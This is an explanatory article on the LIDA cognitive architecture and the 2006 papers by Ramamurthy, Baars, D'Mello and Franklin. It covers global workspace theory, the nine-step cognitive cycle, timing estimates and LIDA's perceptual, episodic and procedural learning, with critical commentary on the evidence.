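# Uma Ramamurthy's 2006 paper on LIDA, global workspace theory and developmental learning

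## The paper, its authors and the theory behind it

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) is a cognitive architecture, a design for the complete control system of an agent, covering perception, memory, learning and the choice of actions. The agent can be a computer program or a robot. Researchers at the University of Memphis developed LIDA from IDA, an earlier program that did personnel work for the US Navy. They based LIDA's overall design on global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's account of what consciousness does for the mind.

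Ramamurthy, Baars and colleagues presented the architecture in *LIDA: A Working Model of Cognition* (2006). They used "working model" to mean a model broad enough to deal with real-world problems. They discussed how to build several kinds of learning into the existing IDA design. Such an agent would go through a developmental period of early learning, in which artificial feelings and emotions would motivate it and help it learn.

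### Three papers and their authors

Three papers on LIDA from these years have similar titles and overlapping authors. The Memphis group's publication list, CCRG's *Papers* (the initials stand for Cognitive Computing Research Group), has a separate entry for each:

- "LIDA: A Working Model of Cognition" is by Uma Ramamurthy, Bernard Baars, Sidney D'Mello and Stan Franklin. It appeared in the proceedings of the 7th International Conference on Cognitive Modeling, held in Trieste in April 2006.
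- "LIDA: A computational model of Global Workspace Theory and developmental learning" is by Ramamurthy, D'Mello and Franklin (2006), who presented it at a different meeting, Brain Inspired Cognitive Systems.
- Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007), seven authors in all, reused that second title for a paper at a symposium on AI and consciousness in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2007.

Baars is an author of "A Working Model of Cognition" but not of "A computational model of Global Workspace Theory and developmental learning". A citation that credits the second paper to Ramamurthy, Baars, D'Mello and Franklin therefore merges the two.

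Ramamurthy and her three co-authors had described the same architecture a few weeks before the Trieste paper, at a symposium at Stanford. *A Cognitive Science Based Machine Learning Architecture* (D'Mello, Franklin and colleagues, 2006) describes each part in turn, and much of its wording reappears almost unchanged in the 2007 paper. This account of LIDA's machinery is based on those two texts, and that of the Trieste paper's aim and argument on its abstract.

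Ramamurthy came to LIDA from work on learning and memory. Her first entries in CCRG's list, from 1998, are "Learning Concepts in Software Agents", written with Franklin and Aregahegn Negatu, and a companion paper on "conscious" learning. By 2003 she had turned to memory, and the programme of ASSC's conference in Memphis that year, *Models and Mechanisms of Consciousness*, lists her speaking with D'Mello and Franklin on modelling memory systems with global workspace theory. She was then at both St Jude Children's Research Hospital and the university. The three later adapted sparse distributed memory, a kind of computer memory that retrieves items by their content, to store recent events. D'Mello and colleagues cite this work as the mechanism of LIDA's short-term memory for events. Ramamurthy's last paper on the group's list dates from 2012. She holds a doctorate in computer science from Memphis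 and now directs research IT at Baylor College of Medicine.

Baars, at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, had presented global workspace theory in a 1988 book. D'Mello, at Memphis, regularly worked with Ramamurthy on the memory papers and was first author of the Stanford paper. Franklin had trained as a mathematician before turning to computer science and cognitive science. In *Academic World of Stan Franklin*, Graesser, Kugele and Strain name him as the principal developer of both IDA and LIDA.

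### Global workspace theory

Baars's theory begins with the puzzle of why a person is conscious of so little at any moment, when the brain does an enormous amount of work at once and long-term memory holds so much. Baars explains this severe limit, which looks like a defect, as a tradeoff for something useful.

In Baars's global workspace theory, the brain is a large collection of specialised processors, nearly all of them unconscious. Each is fairly simple, does one sort of job and exchanges little information with the others. Processors that work together on a task form a coalition, and coalitions handle routine tasks without consciousness. The brain also has a global workspace, a fleeting memory with very little capacity, which coalitions compete to enter. The contents of the winning coalition are then broadcast to all the other processors, and according to the theory this broadcast makes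 those contents conscious.

The broadcast exists to deal with new situations. Habitual processes can manage a familiar situation, but an unfamiliar one requires a combination of skills and memories that has not been assembled before. Every processor receives the same broadcast, and those that can use it respond, so no part of the system needs an overview of which processors suit which situation. A central dispatcher would need such an overview in advance, and it would not cover new situations. Franklin and colleagues call finding the resources needed for the situation at hand the relevance problem, and they regard solving it as the main function of consciousness.

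The same reasoning explains why so little is conscious at any moment. A message that reaches every processor has to be sent alone, because several sent together would tend to overwrite one another. Conscious contents therefore come one at a time, while the unconscious processors keep working in parallel.

The theory also includes contexts, which are unconscious networks that shape what becomes conscious. Baars and Franklin (2003) list them among its basic assumptions in *How conscious experience and working memory interact*. Motives and emotions count as contexts because they set goals, and the brain's executive functions are hierarchies of such goals. The idea matters for LIDA, in which feelings help decide what the agent does next.

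Baars and Franklin's main evidence in that paper comes from working memory, the ability to hold something in mind and use it. A person silently repeating a number can report hearing it, rehearsing it and recalling it, but not how the search of memory found it. The active components of working memory can all be reported accurately, which is the usual test of whether a mental event is conscious. Baars and Franklin explain this by proposing that the conscious contents recruit the unconscious routines that do the detailed work.

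This is suggestive, but reportability alone cannot settle the matter, because a content might be reportable only after winning control of behaviour by some other route. The conscious event would then be a sign of the recruitment, not its cause. Brain recordings give the theory firmer support. In *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, Franklin, Baars and colleagues (2005) point out that nobody could test the idea of a global broadcast directly in human subjects when Baars first proposed it. Since then, they report, dozens of imaging studies have found widespread brain activation with conscious processes but not with unconscious ones. These results concern the broadcast itself and leave open how coalitions form, how they compete and what makes the receiving processors respond, all of which a programmer must settle to build the theory.

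### IDA and the need for a learning successor

IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent) was the group's first large attempt to settle them. The Navy employs personnel staff who assign sailors to new tours of duty, and the group built IDA to automate that entire job. The work involves satisfying many constraints at once, reasoning about time, and negotiating with the sailor in ordinary language. IDA ran on a computer connected to the internet and various databases.

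Codelets, small pieces of code that run independently and each do one simple task, do almost all the work inside IDA. Many wait for a particular kind of situation and act when it occurs. They are the program's version of Baars's processors, and they go through a repeated nine-step cycle with a competition and a broadcast in the middle. Baars and Franklin valued the exercise for the detail it required. For the step in global workspace theory where the broadcast recruits processors, for example, they had to specify which codelets respond and what each does next.

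IDA's weakness was that its designers had built in everything it knew. The web page *Understanding Consciousness & The Brain* describes it as "completely hand crafted". The IDA model did allow for some learning in theory. Baars and Franklin describe sequences of actions becoming automatic through repetition, and new plans forming when no existing one fits. But an agent that depends on its designers for its concepts can only handle situations they have prepared it for.

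D'Mello and colleagues accept that building an agent's knowledge by hand can work in a simple domain that seldom changes, and they note the success of expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge in explicit form. But as the agent's world grows more complex, they argue, writing down everything it must know becomes "an extremely daunting task". The alternative is an agent that starts with basic detectors and basic actions and works out its own ontology, a catalogue of the kinds of things in its world and the relations between them. LIDA adds three kinds of learning to IDA for this purpose: perceptual, episodic (the learning of events) and procedural (the learning of actions).

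The authors also criticized machine learning as it stood in 2006. It needed large and accurate training sets, learned one task at a time, transferred little between tasks and integrated new knowledge poorly with old. People do much better in all these respects, and the authors concluded bluntly, "If you want smart software, copy it after humans." They expected a learned ontology to outperform a built-in one in a complex and changing environment, with far less human effort. The saving in effort is easy to believe, but the claim about performance was a forecast, since they compared no learning agent with a hand-built one.

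### The case for a working model

Most computational models in psychology cover one part of cognition and aim to reproduce experimental results about it. In the Trieste paper, Ramamurthy and colleagues grant that such models are useful but argue that the field also needs a model that integrates findings from neuroscience, cognitive science and AI and can handle real problems.

D'Mello and colleagues explain the reasoning more fully in the Stanford paper. They call experiments the gold standard of scientific evidence, but a model large enough to run an agent has too many parameters to test one by one. A model built around an experiment has too few variables to perceive the world or control action in it, and they say that a simulation drawn from experimental evidence alone "would simply fail in the real world". They conclude that researchers should require a cognitive model both to fit the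 experiments and to work.

On the most sympathetic reading, the demand that a model work constrains the many design choices that experimental data leave open, because a wrong choice may stop the agent from functioning at all. The authors give no example of an experiment-based model failing in this way, though. The constraint is also looser than it first appears, because many different programs could assign sailors to posts, including programs with nothing resembling a workspace or a broadcast. IDA's success would show that its design is sufficient for the task, but not whether human minds use the same design.

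The group draws on experiments largely to decide which parts a mind should have. In one example, rats search a maze with eight arms, four of them baited with food that the experimenters do not replace once a rat has eaten it. Normal rats learn which arms are worth searching and remember which ones they have already emptied. Rats without a working hippocampal system keep the first ability but lose the second. D'Mello and colleagues take this as grounds for giving LIDA separate memories for recognising things and for recalling events. The finding reasonably supports that division, but it cannot show how the finished parts behave together.

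Breadth makes a model's errors harder to trace. When a narrow model of memory predicts the wrong error rate, its author knows roughly where to look, but when a model combines perception, memory, emotion and action, the fault could lie in any component or in the links between them. The modeller can usually repair one part and keep the rest. LIDA shares this problem with older general architectures. D'Mello and colleagues name two with the same ambition: SOAR, which works by explicit rules, and ACT-R, which combines rules with underlying numerical processes. Breadth is therefore no reason to prefer LIDA to either. Their case for LIDA over its rivals depends on its specialised modules and, against SOAR, on its consciousness mechanism and domain-independent ways of learning.

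Franklin, Baars and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2005, asking "How can such a broad model produce anything useful?" They reply that the different aspects of cognition are too closely integrated to be fully understood separately. That is a good reason to want a broad model, but it does not explain how to tell a correct one from an incorrect one. They hope better methods of recording brain activity will help test the model, and they have a precedent in the broadcast hypothesis, which went from untestable to tested within about fifteen years. D'Mello and colleagues likewise call LIDA's hypotheses testable in principle, but add that confirming or refuting them may need finer instruments than existed at the time. The precedent offers limited support because the broadcast hypothesis predicts a large, visible difference in brain activity, whereas most of LIDA's hypotheses concern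 much smaller steps.

In 2006, IDA had a practical task, but the learning that distinguishes LIDA from IDA had not yet been applied to one. The authors write about this learning mostly in the future tense, saying that a LIDA-based agent "will be capable" of learning in several ways. By their own standard of workability, the main test of the new part of the model was still to come.

According to ICCM's *Conference Program* (2006), the LIDA paper was a poster on the Friday evening of the Trieste conference. In an invited talk the next morning, Wayne Gray asked what we can learn from models of integrated cognition that we cannot learn from simpler approaches, and how to evaluate those models. The Memphis group's work later moved somewhat closer to experimental research. In *LIDA: A Systems-level Architecture for Cognition, Emotion, and Learning*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) describe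 an architecture for agents that replicate human experiments as well as perform real-world tasks.

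## The cognitive cycle, from perception to action

LIDA keeps IDA's cognitive cycle, a nine-step sequence that begins with sensing and usually ends with an action. D'Mello and colleagues spend only a sentence or two on most steps, as do Ramamurthy and colleagues in the 2007 paper. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* fills in much of the detail in its longer account of IDA's nearly identical cycle.

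### Steps 1 to 3: interpreting the situation

Step 1 is perception, in which the agent interprets stimuli from outside or within itself. Perceptual codelets search the incoming data, each for its own kind of feature, and activate matching nodes in the slipnet, a network of concepts that the group took from an earlier AI program called Copycat. The nodes stand for individuals, categories and relations. Activation spreads along the links between them until the network settles into a fairly stable pattern, and the most active nodes serve as the agent's interpretation. Every node connects through the links to simple feature detectors, so the agent's concepts stay tied to its sensors. Understanding a whole sentence may take several cycles, but activation fades slowly enough for each cycle to build on the last.

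In step 2, the interpretation and some of the raw data, together called the percept, enter the workspace. This is LIDA's version of the preconscious part of working memory, which holds material that could become conscious but has not yet. Its contents fade within seconds. Meanwhile, codelets combine new percepts with what remains of older ones into larger structures, such as a scene with several objects. People can keep only a few items in working memory, and Franklin, Baars and colleagues attribute this limit to consciousness, not to the preconscious store.

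In step 3, the contents of the workspace cue two further memories. Transient episodic memory keeps recent events for some hours, while declarative memory keeps facts and older events for years. LIDA has both because similar events blur together in long-term memory. Someone who uses the same car park every day, for example, could not rely on long-term memory to recall where they left the car this morning.

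Both memories use sparse distributed memory. In IDA's version, each event is a string of 1,000 binary digits. There are 2^1000 possible strings, far too many to give each its own location, so the memory uses about a million locations scattered at random among them. It stores each event in the thousand or so nearest locations. To retrieve an event, it combines the contents of the locations nearest to the cue, taking the majority value for each digit. The result can serve as a new cue, and a few repetitions usually recover the event even if the original cue was noisy. The retrieved associations join the percept in the workspace, and the authors call the combined contents long-term working memory.

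### Steps 4 and 5: competition and broadcast

By now the workspace may hold far more than the agent can respond to at once. In step 4, attention codelets search it for events that are novel, relevant, urgent or insistent. As D'Mello and colleagues describe them, a new-item codelet responds to a group of features that belong to no known object but lie close together, move together and persist over time, and a similarity codelet responds to two items with several features in common. Other attention codelets arise from the agent's decisions. Intention codelets look for anything that bears on a goal the agent has adopted, and expectation codelets look for the results of its actions.

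When an attention codelet finds suitable content, it forms a coalition with the information codelets that carry it. The better the content matches what the attention codelet looks for, the more activation that codelet receives. The coalitions then compete. The contents of the losing coalitions stay in the workspace until they fade. Until then, they can compete again in later cycles, but with less activation, which gives newer content an advantage.

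Franklin, Baars and colleagues use this mechanism to explain a familiar bias. In an online demonstration, people click through the names of fourteen men and fourteen women, then decide which sex appeared more often. The men are more famous, and people tend to say there were more men. In the model, each remembered name is at the centre of its own coalition, so names become conscious one at a time. Famous names collect more associations from declarative memory over the next few cycles, which strengthens their coalitions. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers already knew the result, and most theories of memory would also predict that famous names are easier to recall.

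In step 5 the winning coalition enters the global workspace, which broadcasts its contents to every codelet in the system. The broadcast also updates the agent's memories, and the authors suggest that in humans it corresponds to subjective experience. Only one coalition can win because, as in Baars's theory, simultaneous broadcasts would overwrite one another. LIDA therefore lets neighbouring cycles overlap in their other steps but keeps the broadcasts in sequence.

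Both LIDA papers also include a coalition manager, a spotlight controller and a broadcast manager in this machinery. Judging by their names, the first assembles coalitions, the second picks the winner and the third sends out its contents, but neither paper describes what each part does. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* cites Myles Bogner's 1999 work for how coalitions form and compete, apparently his Memphis dissertation, *Realizing “Consciousness” In Software Agents*.

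The early papers also leave out two things that a programmer would need: how to calculate the strength of a whole coalition, and when to hold the competition. A decade later Franklin, Madl and colleagues, in *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, addressed both. A coalition's activation depends on four factors:

- how active its contents already are;
- the attention codelet's base-level activation, a stored strength that grows when its coalitions win;
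- how well the contents match what the codelet looks for;
- how recently a very strong coalition has won, because such a win puts all attention codelets into a recovery period in which they give new coalitions less activation.

The coalition with the highest activation wins. A competition starts when any single coalition passes a threshold, when all of them together pass a collective threshold, when no new coalition has arrived for a set time, or when there has been no broadcast for a set time. Under the last rule, something becomes conscious even when nothing important is happening. This is much closer to a working specification, but Franklin and colleagues do not give a formula for combining the four factors, so two programmers could follow their description and build agents that attend to different things.

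### Steps 6 to 9: choosing and acting

In step 6 the broadcast reaches procedural memory, which holds the agent's knowledge of what to do. This memory is a network of schemes, called a scheme net. Each scheme consists of an action, the context in which it applies and its expected result, though the simplest schemes contain only an action and directly control the agent's effectors (its equivalent of muscles). More complex schemes derive from these. Schemes whose context matches the broadcast respond to it, which is how LIDA implements the recruitment that Baars's theory assigns to consciousness.

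In step 7, each responding scheme copies itself into the behavior net, with its blanks filled in from the broadcast. A general scheme for picking up an object might become the behavior of picking up a particular cup. Several behaviors can arrive together as a behavior stream, a partial plan that corresponds to a hierarchy of goals in Baars's theory. The responding schemes use the broadcast, including any feelings in it, to increase the activation of these behaviors. Conditions in the environment can also strengthen behaviors left over from earlier cycles.

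In step 8 the behavior net, which the group adapted from a design by Pattie Maes, chooses a single behavior. Activation comes from four sources: what the behavior already has, the environment, feelings and emotions, and the agent's internal states. It also spreads between linked behaviors. To be chosen, a behavior must meet three conditions:

1. It must be executable in the present circumstances.
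2. Its activation must be above a threshold.
3. Its activation must be the highest among the behaviors that meet the first two conditions.

In step 9 the codelets that make up the chosen behavior carry it out, changing either the world or something inside the agent. The choice also creates an expectation codelet, which monitors the action and tries to bring any failure to consciousness. Like other attention codelets, it has to compete in step 4 of a later cycle. If it wins, the broadcast can recruit schemes that might correct the failure.

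### An illustration: burning toast

Suppose, as an illustration, that a cook is chopping an onion while some bread toasts under the grill.

1. Perceptual codelets detect a sharp smell, and the slipnet settles on "burning".
2. This interpretation enters the workspace, which already holds the onion, the knife and a song on the radio.
3. It cues transient episodic memory, which returns the event of putting bread under the grill five minutes ago. Declarative memory adds the fact that toast can catch fire.
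4. An attention codelet for urgent events forms a coalition from the smell, the bread and the grill. Other coalitions form around the onion and the song.
5. The coalition about the toast has the highest activation, and its contents go out to the whole system.
6. Schemes for pulling out a grill pan, turning off a grill and opening a window respond.
7. Each places a copy in the behavior net, with the details of this pan, this grill and this window.
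8. Pulling out the pan has the most activation, but it is not executable because the cook's hands are full. Some of its activation spreads to putting down the knife, which is executable, above the threshold and now stronger than any other executable behavior.
9. The cook puts down the knife, and an expectation codelet looks for a free hand. Saving the toast takes at least one more cycle.

The process is less rigid than the numbered order suggests. In the tutorial, Franklin and colleagues explain that LIDA's modules all run at the same time, each responding to whatever has reached it. Only the broadcast and the selection of a behavior have to happen one at a time.

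### Decisions that take many cycles

The choice in step 8 is unconscious, though it uses conscious information. Deliberately weighing whether to do something is a slower process that runs over many cycles in LIDA. Ramamurthy and colleagues explain such voluntary action with a theory that William James published in 1890 and Baars later adopted. James held that people act on any idea of an action that comes to mind unless an objection or a different proposal also comes to mind.

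LIDA uses three kinds of codelet to choose an action. A proposing attention codelet brings a possible action to consciousness, and a timekeeper codelet starts a timer. If nothing opposes the proposal within a given period, the timekeeper selects the action. An objecting attention codelet can stop the timer by bringing its objection to consciousness, and a rival proposal resets the timer.

Franklin and colleagues add a supporting codelet and give the example of a thirsty agent considering a beer. The objection that it is too early stops the timer, and the reply that it is not that early starts it again. A proposal to drink water instead might follow, with its own timer. If a timer runs out, its proposal becomes a goal, and the agent creates an intention codelet to look for ways to achieve it. This argument could go on forever, so later versions of the model would weaken a proposal each time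 it returns to consciousness, or allow less time after each restart.

With this design, an agent can act on a bad idea because the objection arrived late or lost the competition, which seems a fair description of how people sometimes behave. The 2007 paper does not specify how long the timekeeper should wait, though this would determine how impulsive an agent is. IDA had used a form of volition when negotiating with sailors, but the tutorial lists voluntary decision making as not yet implemented in LIDA, either in the group's general software or in any individual agent.

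Practice, by contrast, removes the need for consciousness. At first, each behavior in a stream needs a broadcast to recruit it. With repetition, the behaviors become directly associated and each can trigger the next, as when someone walks along an empty pavement while thinking about something else. Ramamurthy and colleagues call this automatization. Expectation codelets continue to monitor the sequence, and a failure that becomes conscious suspends the automatic links. Automatization was also designed but not implemented in LIDA at the time of the tutorial.

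### How long a cycle takes

The early papers estimate that people go through five to ten cognitive cycles a second, which would allow 100 to 200 milliseconds for each if they didn't overlap. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* gives this figure for the length of a cycle, partly because researchers had found patterns of brain activity that recur at about that interval. In *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011) estimated how long each phase takes separately, from experiments on people.

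| Phase | Estimate | An example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 80–100 ms after the stimulus | Magnetic pulses to the brain disrupt vision most in this window |
| Start of the conscious broadcast | 200–280 ms after the stimulus | Recordings from inside the brain show when its response to a visible word departs from its response to a hidden one |
| Action selection | 60–110 ms after the broadcast starts | Eye movements began 107 ms later when people succeeded in changing their plan |
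| Whole cycle | 260–390 ms | Sum of the time to broadcast and action selection |

On these figures, a single cycle takes longer than was assumed in the early papers, and only about three would fit into a second if they ran one after another. At five cycles a second, a new one would have to start every 200 milliseconds, before the previous one had finished. At ten a second, three or four would have to be in progress at once. The model allows cycles to overlap, so the longer cycle does not by itself rule out the earlier rate.

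Broadcasts cannot overlap, which limits how many can occur each second. Madl and colleagues argue that each new conscious content depends on a slow brain rhythm of four to seven waves a second. If so, and if every cycle includes a broadcast, people could manage five cycles a second but not ten. Franklin and colleagues' tutorial nevertheless cites the 2011 study for a rate of about ten broadcasts a second.

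The estimates are rough. Most of the experiments used very simple stimuli and required no recall, and Madl and colleagues expect more demanding tasks to take longer. They had few results for the duration of action selection. They calculated several of those times by subtracting one measurement from another, sometimes across different studies, and excluded one low value of 20 milliseconds as an outlier.

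Madl and colleagues also built two software agents. The first, the LIDA Reaction Time agent, had to press a button when a red light turned green. Over 30 trials it took 283 milliseconds on average, compared with about 200 for adults. They attributed the difference mainly to expectation, since people prepare to press before the light changes and LIDA had no mechanism for this.

The result is weak evidence for the cycle, because the authors set the agent's timing by hand. The agent updated its sensory memory every 20 milliseconds, ran its feature detectors every 30 and its attention codelets every 200, and looked for an action every 110. A separate setting started a broadcast if 200 milliseconds passed without one. The authors chose the perception and attention settings so that the broadcast would fall within their estimate for humans, so the total of around 283 milliseconds mostly reflects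 those choices. The task also bypassed the most distinctive parts of LIDA. It used no episodic memory and involved no competition, because the global workspace held only one coalition at a time and only one action was ever applicable.

The second agent addressed a harder question, whether consciousness comes in separate moments. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport, twelve people watched a line jump upward through twelve positions on a screen, which then went blank for an equal time before the line started again. They adjusted the speed until they saw all the lines at once, without movement. If consciousness came in separate moments with nothing carried over, people who started slow and sped up should have stopped at a cycle about twice as long as those who started fast and slowed down. But the averages were close, at 95.5 and 81.4 milliseconds.

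The LIDA agent stopped at 96 milliseconds in both directions. In a version of the task without the blank period, it stopped at 84 milliseconds in both, while people had averaged 86.2 and 70.7. The agent does not reproduce this human gap of about 15 milliseconds, which Madl and colleagues regard as not significant. Its moments of consciousness are separate, but a percept can persist from one into the next, which removes the twofold difference. Allport's result therefore does not rule out every theory of separate moments. The agent's results do not show that LIDA's version is correct, however, because a theory of continuous consciousness also predicts a single threshold.

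Madl and colleagues acknowledge that such matching results prove neither the cognitive cycle nor their timings. They propose a stronger test, in which LIDA agents would reproduce many different experiments without changing their internal settings. A later agent reproduced the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets in a rapid series when a distractor comes between them. But it relied on a further assumption, an attentional resource that takes about 400 milliseconds to recover, so it does not show that the original design and settings would have been enough.

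## How LIDA learns from what is broadcast

The broadcast in step 5 of the cognitive cycle recruits schemes for the agent's next action and triggers learning. With each broadcast, LIDA updates its network of concepts, its memory of recent events and its store of schemes. Learning therefore continues while the agent runs, with no separate training phase. In the Stanford paper, D'Mello and colleagues base this learning on two premises, which Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues repeat in the 2007 paper. The premises are that conscious awareness is sufficient for learning and that feelings and emotions modulate learning, so its rate varies with arousal.

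### Whether awareness is enough

The evidence for the first premise is a comparison with subliminal learning, in which people pick up information from stimuli they do not notice. Both papers accept that this seems to happen but describe its effects as quite small compared with those of conscious learning. They cite Lionel Standing's finding that people who saw 10,000 pictures for five seconds each later recognised 96% of them, without having intended to learn. They also cite Harry Bahrick's finding that people could recall school Spanish 50 years later. The Stanford paper adds that no study of subliminal learning had reported effects nearly as long-lasting.

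Standing's own report does not support the account of the picture study. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, describes five students who watched 2,000 slides a day for five days. They then saw 160 pairs of pictures, each with one old picture and one new, and chose the more familiar. They made 27.2 errors on average, which is an accuracy of 83%. Guessing alone would give 50%, so Standing estimated how many pictures they had really retained:

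retained = S(T − 2E)/T = 10,000 × (160 − 54.4)/160 = 6,600

Here S is the number of pictures shown, T the number of test pairs and E the average number of errors. The 96 in the results is the estimated number retained out of 100 especially striking pictures. Standing also told the students to concentrate and try to learn the pictures for a memory test, so the study cannot show that intention is unnecessary. The same mistakes appear in *The Role of Consciousness in Memory*, and the two LIDA papers repeat that passage almost word for word.

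The general point that people remember much of what they consciously see still largely holds with the corrected figure. Standing, Conezio and Haber, in *Perception and memory for pictures* (1970), found over 90% accuracy for 2,560 photographs up to three days later. Jarrett (2008), in *Human memory capacity is mahusive!*, describes a study in which Timothy Brady and colleagues showed 14 people 2,500 everyday objects for three seconds each. Ten minutes later, they were remarkably accurate at telling old objects from new. But they had been watching for repeats throughout, which gave them a reason to remember. Bahrick's subjects had studied Spanish in class, so that finding also concerns deliberate study.

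This kind of evidence also couldn't establish the premise that awareness is sufficient for learning. If conscious learning is much stronger than subliminal learning, then awareness helps and may even be necessary. If awareness were sufficient, people would learn everything they become conscious of, but Standing estimated that the students failed to retain about a third of the pictures. Ramamurthy and her colleagues could answer that every picture left a trace and some traces faded, as their design would predict. But that would make the premise very hard to test, because no forgotten picture could count against it.

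Amnesia is a more serious problem. D'Mello and colleagues cite patients who have lost much of their declarative memory but can still learn to recognise things, as evidence that declarative memory and recognition depend on separate mechanisms. Such patients can be fully conscious of an event and later have no memory of it, so awareness is sufficient for episodic learning in people only if the relevant memory system is working.

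In *Perceptual Memory and Learning* (2005), Franklin concedes that this premise may be the most controversial one behind the design. He considers an objection from implicit learning, in which people who study strings of letters produced by a hidden grammar can learn to tell well-formed strings from ill-formed ones without learning the rules. Franklin replies that they were conscious of the strings and that someone told them which ones were well-formed. This reply defends the idea that learning requires consciousness, but it does not show that consciousness is enough for learning.

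The example also shows a gap in LIDA. LIDA creates a new category or relation only when the similarity or relation itself is broadcast, but the rules of the grammar never become conscious. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* attributes implicit learning to unconscious inferences from conscious examples, but D'Mello and colleagues include no such process in their account of perceptual learning.

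The premise is easier to defend as a rule for building software. The agent stores whatever it broadcasts without judging whether it will be useful. Many associations form, and they decay unless later experience reinforces them. Competition for the global workspace limits how much is stored, since only one coalition can win at a time.

### Emotion and the strength of memories

For the second premise, the paper cites a 1908 study in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks for entering the wrong one of two boxes. Stronger shocks led to faster learning when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but moderate shocks worked better than strong ones when the choice was difficult. The experiment varied shock strength, so applying its results to arousal and emotion in general is a considerable extension.

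In 2005 Franklin wrote that stronger feelings produce stronger memories. The 2007 paper adds "up to a point", which fits the mouse results better, but it does not specify where that point lies. Strong feelings also act earlier in the cycle, by improving a coalition's chances of winning the competition. A frightening event is therefore more likely to enter memory and, if it does, likely to leave a stronger trace.

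LIDA records the strength of a concept or scheme as its base-level activation. Reinforcement raises this along a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve that levels off near the top. The authors give no formula, but the logistic function is a common curve of this shape:

activation = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Suppose each reinforcement adds 1 to x, high arousal doubles the step, and a period without reinforcement subtracts 1. These illustrative numbers are not from the paper.

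| | Weak memory | Strong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting activation | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| After one reinforcement | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| After one reinforcement at high arousal | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| After one period without reinforcement | 0.27 | 0.88 |

A weak memory strengthens a lot with one repetition and weakens a lot without it, while a strong one barely changes. This fits Franklin's expectation that new, weak perceptual memories will disappear extraordinarily quickly and saturated ones will last for decades.

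But an S-shaped curve is also flat at the bottom, where one step on the logistic curve would raise activation only from 0.02 to 0.05. D'Mello and colleagues say that early reinforcement is very rapid, which is true only if a new memory starts on the steep middle part of the curve. They give new nodes and schemes some initial activation, which for nodes depends on arousal, but they do not say how much. A programmer would have to choose a value, and that choice would largely determine how many memories of one-off experiences survive.

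### Perceptual learning

Perceptual learning changes the slipnet, LIDA's network of concepts. In the simplest case, an existing concept or relation appears in a broadcast and its node gains base-level activation. The slipnet can also acquire three kinds of new node, each with the help of a specialised attention codelet.

- **Objects.** When a new-item codelet wins the competition, LIDA creates a node for the unfamiliar object and links the detectors of its features to it.
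- **Categories.** When a similarity codelet brings a likeness between two items to consciousness, LIDA creates a category node, with a link from each item to show that it is a member.
- **Relations.** Perceptual codelets build a structure in the workspace by applying a known relation to particular objects. If a relation-noting codelet brings the structure to consciousness, LIDA stores it as a new node. The authors compare this to a relation that "pops into mind".

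A household robot might first see a cat as a patch of grey fur that moves as a unit, and create a node for it. When a second cat appears, the robot could notice what the two have in common and form a category. Later it might notice that one cat is under the table and store that relation. The robot doesn't need labelled examples, and a single conscious encounter is enough to create a node.

It is less clear how the robot would recognize the same cat again. From another angle, the cat might share few features with the stored node, and the robot could create a second node for it. The robot could also mistake a different object for the cat, since almost any two objects share some features and the authors do not say how many a category requires. Reinforcement would tend to preserve the more useful nodes, but only if the feature detectors pick out the right properties.

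Franklin gives the example of honeybees, which researchers have trained to identify letters regardless of size, colour, position or font. A LIDA agent could do the same only if its designers supplied features that stayed constant across all those changes.

### Episodic learning

Episodic learning records what happened, where and when. In each cycle, LIDA traces the concepts in the broadcast event back along the slipnet's links to the primitive feature detectors. It stores the resulting pattern in transient episodic memory, along with the agent's feelings and actions. To recall the event, it retrieves the pattern and passes it through the slipnet again to recover the concepts.

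The store is a modified version of the sparse distributed memory described for step 3 of the cycle. Because LIDA stores features instead of finished concepts, it should interpret an old event using the concepts it has at the time of recall. The robot that had not yet learned to recognise cats might later remember the grey patch as a cat. The authors do not discuss this possibility, though it seems to follow from their design.

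Transient memories fade within hours. From time to time, while the agent is offline, LIDA copies those that have not yet decayed into declarative memory. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* proposes that in humans, too, conscious events can enter long-term memory only through this kind of consolidation. If so, an event that fades before consolidation is lost permanently, and strong emotion would help an event survive until then. Neither LIDA paper specifies how often consolidation should happen, although the interval would matter a great deal when memories fade this quickly.

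### Procedural learning

The agent learns to act by trying things out. Its designers give it empty schemes, which contain only a primitive action. D'Mello, Ramamurthy and colleagues, in *A Procedural Learning Mechanism for Novel Skill Acquisition* (2006), explain how it builds on them:

1. The behavior net selects a copy of an empty scheme. With no context to satisfy, the scheme counts as applicable in any situation.
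2. Before the action takes place, the scheme creates an expectation codelet.
3. After the action, the codelet looks for changes in the environment and tries to bring them to consciousness.
4. If it succeeds, LIDA creates a new scheme. What was conscious just before the action becomes its context, and what the codelet brought to consciousness afterwards becomes its result. If such a scheme already exists, LIDA reinforces it.

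For example, a robot next to a pedal bin might push its foot down and see the lid open. It would then have a scheme with the bin as the context, pushing down as the action and an open lid as the result. Each repetition with the same outcome increases the scheme's base-level activation, which estimates how reliably the action produces the result. A separate current activation measures how relevant the scheme is at the moment.

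The mechanism is a simplified version of one that Gary Drescher published in 1991. Drescher's program kept several reliability statistics for each scheme, whereas LIDA keeps only base-level activation, which requires less computation. The other main difference is that learning in LIDA depends on the contents of consciousness. This narrows what the agent has to consider, because only conscious information can become part of the context.

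That filter can let irrelevant details through. If the robot was conscious of a song on the radio when it pressed the pedal, the song would become part of the context. The paper describes no way to remove it. Presumably the robot would press the pedal again in silence and create a second scheme, which would gain strength more often than the first. The result also consists only of what becomes conscious right after the action, so a robot that turned on an oven would have no obvious way to learn that this made the kitchen warmer twenty minutes later.

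LIDA can combine simple schemes into more complex ones. When an attention codelet detects two actions happening at about the same time and brings this to consciousness, LIDA creates a scheme that includes both actions and merges their contexts and results. When one action follows soon after another, LIDA links them into a sequence. By repeating this, the agent can build long plans.

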